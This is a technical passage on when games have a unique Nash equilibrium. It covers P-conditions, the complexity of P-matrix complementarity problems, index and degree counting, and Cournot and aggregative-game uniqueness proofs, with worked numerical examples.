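A derivative describes how one equilibrium responds to small changes in parameters, but players may leave that equilibrium as the parameters change further. In Parise and Ozdaglar's model of a race, two players choose efforts between 1 and 5, and the best response to an effort z is 1 + γz(5 − z), or 5 if that is less. A player tries harder against a close rival but is discouraged by one who is far ahead. The interaction matrix test guarantees a unique equilibrium for γ below 0.2, though the equilibrium is in fact unique until γ reaches 0.4866. Below that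 value, both players exert the same effort, which rises with γ.

Above γ = 0.4866, the equal-effort equilibrium still exists and effort in it rises smoothly with γ, but it is unstable. Two new stable equilibria appear, in which one player works harder than the other. Total effort in these equilibria falls as γ increases, so extrapolating from the derivative would wrongly predict an increase.

### How hard the equilibrium is to compute

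A computer can find the equilibrium without simulating the players' best responses. If F is strongly monotone with constant α and Lipschitz with constant M, a projection step of size α/M² multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most √(1 − α²/M²). Repeating this step converges even in the games above where best responses cycle, though slowly when α is small compared with M.

With quadratic costs and non-negative strategies, the equilibrium solves a linear complementarity problem. *Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems* (Ma, Végh and Vladu, 2026) notes that interior-point methods solve this problem in polynomial time if its matrix is monotone. If the matrix is only a P-matrix, no polynomial-time algorithm is known, even though there is always exactly one solution. *CLS: New Problems and Completeness* (2017) traces the open problem back at least to 1978, when Murty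 constructed examples on which pivoting methods such as Lemke's algorithm take exponentially many steps.

The problem is probably not NP-hard, since Megiddo showed that if it were, NP would equal coNP. Computer scientists place it in a smaller class called UEOPL, short for "unique end of potential line". *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem that defines the class. It concerns a line of points that may be exponentially long. From any point, a short computation gives the next point, the previous point and a number that rises along the line. The task is to find the end, and walking there step by step may take too long.

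*Unique End of Potential Line* (2018) translates P-matrix problems into this form using the path that Lemke's algorithm follows. Checking in advance that a matrix is a P-matrix is hard, so a solver may instead return evidence that it is not. According to *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026), UEOPL is the lowest widely studied non-trivial class of search problems that always have a solution. Batziou and colleagues review cryptographic evidence that some problems in UEOPL have no polynomial-time algorithm. This does not settle the P-matrix case, because a problem in the class can be easier than the hardest ones.

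#### Distance from monotonicity

Interior-point methods also work for P-matrices, but their running time depends on how far the matrix A is from being monotone. This is measured by the handicap number κ, the smallest κ ≥ 0 such that, for every vector w, the sum of the positive products w_h(Aw)_h, multiplied by 1 + 4κ, is at least the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones. For a monotone matrix, κ is zero. For more than three decades, the best general bounds on the number of steps grew in proportion to 1 + κ. Ma and colleagues reduce this factor to the square root of 1 + κ, but their bound grows somewhat faster with the number of variables.

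The three-player cycle has a handicap number κ of only ¾, so a computer can solve it easily, even though players who adjust towards their best responses almost never find the solution. In general, though, κ can be exponentially large in the length of the input.

*Handicap reduction for linear complementarity problems* (E.-Nagy and Végh, 2026) lowers κ by multiplying the rows of the matrix by positive numbers. When each player chooses a single number, these multipliers are Rosen's weights. Suppose the players are ordered and F^i is x^i minus the sum of the earlier players' strategies. Then κ grows exponentially with the number of players, but suitable weights reduce it to zero. The paper also gives an algorithm whose running time depends on the smallest κ that weights can achieve, even though the algorithm isn't given those weights in advance.

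Weights cannot always make κ small. With three players in a circle and F^i = x^i + ax^(i+1) − x^(i−1), where a is at least 3, κ is at least (a − 3)/8 for any choice of weights. Since a large a can be written in few digits, this bound can be exponential in the length of the input.

#### What changed in 2026

*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) studies maps that shrink the largest coordinate difference between any two points by a fixed factor. In a game with bounded single-number strategies that passes the interaction matrix test, the best-response map is such a map if each strategy is measured in units of u_i. Repeated best responses need a number of rounds proportional to 1/(1 − δ), which can be exponential in the length of the input. The new algorithm's running time depends only on the logarithm of that number, raised to a power that grows like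 the squared logarithm of the number of players. This makes the algorithm slower than a polynomial-time one but far faster than an exponential-time one.

The same algorithm solves several families of stochastic games, in which chance helps determine the next state. Soleymani and Farina note that OpenAI released similarly fast algorithms for some of these families at the same time. Ma and colleagues point out that many such games reduce to P-matrix problems, but these reductions do not turn P-matrix problems into games. In November 2026 they still wrote that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for the general P-matrix problem. The block P condition is the same as the P condition when every player chooses a single number, so the lack of a known polynomial-time algorithm extends to games that satisfy the block condition.

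## Can the equilibrium be unique when no P-condition holds?

A particular game can have a single equilibrium even when every P-condition fails.

Arefizadeh and Nedić give a small example. Two players choose non-negative numbers x1 and x2, with costs ½x1² + 2x1x2 and ½x2² + 3x1x2, so

F = (x1 + 2x2, 3x1 + x2).

A player who chooses any positive number would gain by lowering it, so (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. But F is not a P-function. From (0, 1) to (1, 0), x changes by (1, −1) and F by (−1, 2), so the product of the two changes is negative in both coordinates.

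Subtracting x1 from the first cost and x2 from the second gives each player a reason to act. The gradient map becomes (x1 + 2x2 − 1, 3x1 + x2 − 1), and the game has three equilibria: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/5, 2/5). If F had been an affine P-function, no such change could have produced a second equilibrium.

Many other changes leave the equilibrium unique. Suppose the subtracted terms are a1x1 and a2x2, with a1 and a2 positive. Player 2's best response to a1 is zero if a2 ≤ 3a1, and player 1's best response to a2 is zero if a1 ≤ 2a2. When both inequalities hold, (a1, 0) and (0, a2) are both equilibria. When one fails, only one equilibrium remains. Uniqueness here depends on how unequal the incentives are, which cannot be determined from the Jacobian alone.

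### An existence theorem without a P-condition

Arefizadeh and Nedić use their example to illustrate an existence theorem based on the normal map. This is the extended map from the proof of the Gale–Nikaido theorem, now for any closed convex set K:

n(u) = u − p + F(p).

Here p is the projection of u onto K, and each zero of n corresponds to one solution of VI(K, F).

The normal map has kinks where the projection starts or stops clipping a coordinate. At a kink, its generalised Jacobian is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of ordinary Jacobians at nearby smooth points. The theorem assumes that F is locally Lipschitz, which means that its rate of change is bounded near every point, and adds two conditions:

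- The normal map is norm coercive: the length of n(u) goes to infinity whenever the length of u does.
- Wherever n(u) is not zero, no matrix M in the generalised Jacobian at u satisfies Mᵀn(u) = 0.

The proof that a solution exists uses the squared length of n(u), which has a minimum by the first condition. At a minimum, some M satisfies Mᵀn(u) = 0, so n(u) = 0 by the second condition. Brouwer's theorem already gives a solution when K is bounded, so the result matters for unbounded sets.

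In the example without incentives, n(u) = (u1 + 2max(u2, 0), 3max(u1, 0) + u2). On the kink where u1 > 0 and u2 = 0, n(u) = u1(1, 3), and the generalised Jacobian contains the matrices M with rows (1, 2α) and (3, 1) for α between 0 and 1. M is singular at α = 1/6, so a simpler version of the theorem, which requires every matrix to be invertible, does not apply. The full version applies because Mᵀn(u) = u1(10, 3 + 2α) is never zero on this kink, and the same condition holds at the other kinks.

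The theorem does not guarantee uniqueness. For example, on the real line, let F(x) be 0 between −1 and 1, x − 1 above that interval and x + 1 below it. Both conditions hold, but every point from −1 to 1 is a solution.

But the two conditions do rule out separate solutions. If the zeros of n formed two separate groups, any path between them would pass through points where the squared length of n is positive. By the mountain pass theorem, the lowest such crossing is a stationary point where n is not zero, which the second condition rules out. So an isolated solution is the only one. In the game with three equilibria, one such crossing is at u = (0.4, 0). The normal map equals (−0.6, 0.2) there, and the matrix with α = 1/6 sends it to zero, so the game fails the second condition and the uniqueness theorem does not cover it.

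### Counting equilibria by their signs

Another approach gives each equilibrium a sign, called its index, and shows that the signs must add up to 1.

The case of one variable on an interval [a, b] shows why. A solution counts +1 if F crosses zero upwards there, −1 if F crosses downwards, and +1 if it is an endpoint where F is not zero. If F(a) > 0, the first solution from the left is a. If F(a) < 0, it is an upward crossing, or b if F never crosses zero. After a solution that counts +1, F stays positive until it crosses downwards, and then it must either cross upwards again or reach b while negative, which makes b a solution. The signs therefore alternate, starting and ending with +1.

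On a box with several coordinates, a coordinate is free at a solution if it lies strictly between its limits. The index of a solution is the sign of the determinant of F's Jacobian restricted to the free coordinates, or +1 if no coordinate is free. The count requires that determinant to be non-zero at every solution. It also requires strict complementarity, meaning that F_h is non-zero for every coordinate h at a limit.

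The signs add up to 1 because their sum is the topological degree of the normal map, a notion that appeared in the proof of the Gale–Nikaido theorem. When K is bounded, this degree is 1 whatever F is, because we can deform the normal map continuously into the map u − x₀, for some fixed x₀, without any zeros escaping to infinity. The sum includes only the signs at the solutions, so if they are all positive, there is exactly one solution.

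In the game with three equilibria, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one free coordinate with own curvature 1, so both count +1. At (1/5, 2/5) both coordinates are free and the determinant is −5, so it counts −1. (The strategy sets are unbounded, but F pushes players back from large values, which is enough.)

If the incentives are (1, 4) instead, an equilibrium could have a negative sign only if both players chose positive numbers. The two equations would then give x1 = 7/5 and x2 = −1/5, which is not feasible. Every equilibrium therefore counts +1, so there is only one.

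The method also works when each player has a budget, if we restrict the Jacobian to the moves that keep the binding constraints binding. The four-variable game with c = e = 4 and budgets has three equilibria. In two of them, both players put everything into the same activity. No such move exists there, so each of these equilibria counts +1. In the third, both players split their budgets evenly, and each can trade one activity for the other. The restricted Jacobian has rows (1, −2) and (−2, 1) and determinant −3, so this equilibrium counts −1.

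If an algorithm finds an equilibrium that counts −1 and the regularity conditions hold, at least two more equilibria exist. Finding one that counts +1 does not settle whether there are others.

### Determinants at the equilibria only

Kolstad and Mathiesen (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Uniqueness of a Cournot Equilibrium*, apply the index to firms that sell the same good and choose quantities. They credit Saigal and Simon's 1973 work on complementarity problems with the underlying result. Firm i produces q_i at cost C_i(q_i), and the price P(Q) depends on total output Q. Their assumptions are:

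- Costs and the price function are twice continuously differentiable.
- Beyond some bounded region of outputs, every firm's marginal profit is negative.
- Each firm's profit is pseudoconcave in its own output, so that its first-order condition identifies a global maximum.
- At every equilibrium, each inactive firm would strictly lose by starting to produce, and the Jacobian for the active firms is invertible.

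Under these assumptions, the equilibrium is unique if and only if the determinant for the active firms is positive at every equilibrium. The "only if" part holds because the signs of these determinants sum to 1 over all equilibria, so if there is only one equilibrium, its determinant must be positive. This part applies to the particular market, whereas the converse for P-functions concerns a family of games.

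If C_j″ exceeds P′ for every active firm, the determinant has the same sign as

1 − Σ (P′ + q_jP″)/(C_j″ − P′),

where the sum runs over the active firms. The numerator is the effect of a rival's output on firm j's marginal revenue. If it is negative for every firm, as with a downward-sloping straight-line demand curve, the expression is positive. Kolstad and Mathiesen conclude that marginal revenue can rise with rivals' output for some firms, as long as it does not rise too much on average.

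A market with price P = 1/(1 + Q)³, in which each firm i has a constant unit cost c_i > 0, shows what the local test adds. A firm's profit stops being concave once its output exceeds half of 1 + Q, so F is not a P-function on the non-negative outputs. Profit is still pseudoconcave, because it curves downwards wherever its slope is zero.

At an equilibrium, an active firm's first-order condition is

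1 − 3q_i/(1 + Q) = c_i(1 + Q)³.

The right-hand side is positive, so q_i is less than a third of 1 + Q. With M active firms, the sum in the determinant formula is 4Q/(1 + Q) − M. If M is at least 3, this sum is below 4 − M, which is at most 1. If M is 1 or 2, the bound on each q_i implies that the sum is below M/3. The sum is less than 1 in both cases, which proves, without finding an equilibrium, that the determinant is positive at every equilibrium.

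The argument still has a gap, because an inactive firm might be exactly indifferent about entering. Kolstad and Mathiesen point out that a small change in costs or demand removes this indifference. But Simsek and colleagues object that strict complementarity, which rules out such indifference, is hard to verify without first finding all the solutions, and they cite Gaudet and Salant's 1991 finding that the condition often fails in practical examples.

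Their theorem replaces it with a condition on more determinants. The solution is unique if, at each solution, the determinant is positive for every group that contains all the free coordinates and otherwise only coordinates with F_h = 0. The theorem covers bounded boxes, and also non-negative strategies if, outside some bounded region, F always pushes at least one coordinate back. F must be continuous everywhere but needs to be continuously differentiable only at the solutions.

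To prove it, Simsek and colleagues take a solution with a coordinate h at a limit where F_h = 0. They add a small bump to F_h near that solution, which makes F_h non-zero there without creating or removing solutions. After finitely many such steps, strict complementarity holds and they can count the signs. In the market above, each indifferent firm adds −1 to the sum, which keeps the determinant positive, so the equilibrium is unique in that case too.

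Arefizadeh and Nedić's original game fails this test because at (0, 0) both players are indifferent to first order and the group containing both has determinant −5. The failure matters because incentives of (ε, ε), however small ε > 0 is, turn the one equilibrium into three.

### How much a local condition can gain

The two-player race of Parise and Ozdaglar is a numerical example of the difference between local and global conditions. In this game, the best response to an effort z between 1 and 5 is 1 + γz(5 − z), capped at 5.

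The slope of the best response is γ(5 − 2z), which is −5γ at z = 5. Own curvature is 1, so the interaction matrix test requires 5γ < 1, which gives the limit of 0.2. A better P-condition would not raise this limit, because the determinant of the Jacobian at (5, 5) is 1 − 25γ². This is negative for any γ above 0.2, so F is not a P-function for those values.

But no equilibrium is near (5, 5) at these values of γ. Since z(5 − z) is never more than 6.25, no best response exceeds 1 + 6.25γ. If γ is at most 0.48, this upper bound is at most 4. Both efforts then lie between 1 and 4, where z(5 − z) is at least 4, so no equilibrium effort is below 1 + 4γ. On the smaller box between these two bounds, the interaction matrix test guarantees uniqueness for γ up to about 0.427, more than double the previous range.

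Solving the best-response equations gives the exact limit. If x and y are unequal equilibrium efforts, subtracting one equation from the other gives x + y = 5 + 1/γ, and adding them gives xy = (4 + 1/γ)/γ. Two different real numbers satisfy both conditions only if γ > 0.4866. At γ = ½ the equilibria are (3, 4), (4, 3) and a third in which both efforts are about 3.56. The determinant is ¼ at each of the first two and about −0.13 at the third. At γ = 0.4866 the slope of the best response at equal efforts reaches −1. Above that value the determinant there is negative, so by the index formula there must be at least two more equilibria.

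The local condition is much sharper here, but a modeller who doesn't know the equilibria needs another way to restrict them, such as the first-order conditions in the Cournot example or the bounds on effort in the race. The result is also less robust, because the modeller has to repeat the argument for each subsidy or new limit on the strategies, while a P-condition covers them all as long as K remains the right kind of product. For a policy exercise with many scenarios, the global condition is usually worth trying first, on the smallest box that is certain to contain every equilibrium.

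### Potentials and totals

Special structure can establish uniqueness without determinants. A game with a strictly convex potential has a unique equilibrium, but its F is strictly monotone, so the P-conditions already cover this case. The potential is more useful when it becomes convex only after a change of variables.

One of the examples in Simsek and colleagues has this property. F is the gradient of

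f(p) = Σ d_i log(p_(−i)/p_i),

where the d_i are positive, p_(−i) is 1 plus the sum of the other variables, and each of two or more variables lies in an interval of positive numbers. We can read it as a game in which every player pays the same cost f. This cost need not be convex, and Simsek and colleagues prove uniqueness by substituting F_i = 0 into the Jacobian at a solution. There is also a shorter way. As a function of the logarithms of the p_i, f is strictly convex, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. Its derivative in log p_i is p_iF_i, which has the same sign as F_i, and the box remains a box. The solutions are therefore the same in both sets of variables, and there is only one.

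In an aggregative game, each player chooses a number, and marginal profit t_i(x_i, y) depends only on that number and on the total y. Cournot competition is the standard case. A technique that originated with Reinhard Selten and Ferenc Szidarovszky reduces such a game to one equation in y. It gives uniqueness for non-negative strategies if t_i is continuous and two conditions hold for every player:

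- For a fixed total, t_i falls as x_i rises.
- If the player keeps a fixed positive share of the total, then once t_i reaches zero, it is negative at every larger total.

Suppose two equilibria had totals y < y′. A player with a positive share at y has t_i = 0. At y′ the same share would make t_i negative, so the player's share must be smaller. A player with no share at y has none at y′ either, because otherwise some small share would have negative marginal profit at y and positive marginal profit at y′, which the second condition rules out. The shares at y′ would therefore add up to less than 1, which is impossible. Two equilibria can't have the same total either, because the first condition determines each x_i from y.

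The market with price 1/(1 + Q)³ meets both conditions. When a firm's share of total output is fixed, its marginal revenue falls as the total grows, as long as marginal revenue is positive, so its marginal profit can reach zero only once. This proof needs no derivatives and no assumption about indifferent firms. It also gives a way to compute the equilibrium. At total output y, an active firm with unit cost c_i produces (1 + y)(1 − c_i(1 + y)³)/3, and the equilibrium total is the y that equals the sum of these outputs. With two firms and unit costs of 1/32, the total is 1 and each firm produces ½.

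The argument compares two totals, one of which must be at least as large as the other. Vector strategies usually have a total for each coordinate, and one total can rise while another falls, as happens in Harks's congestion games. On each road in these games, a player's marginal cost rises with the player's own traffic and with the total traffic. This would guarantee a unique equilibrium if there were only one road and each player chose how much traffic to send. With several roads and costs that grow as fast as the ninth power of the load, some of these games have more than one equilibrium.
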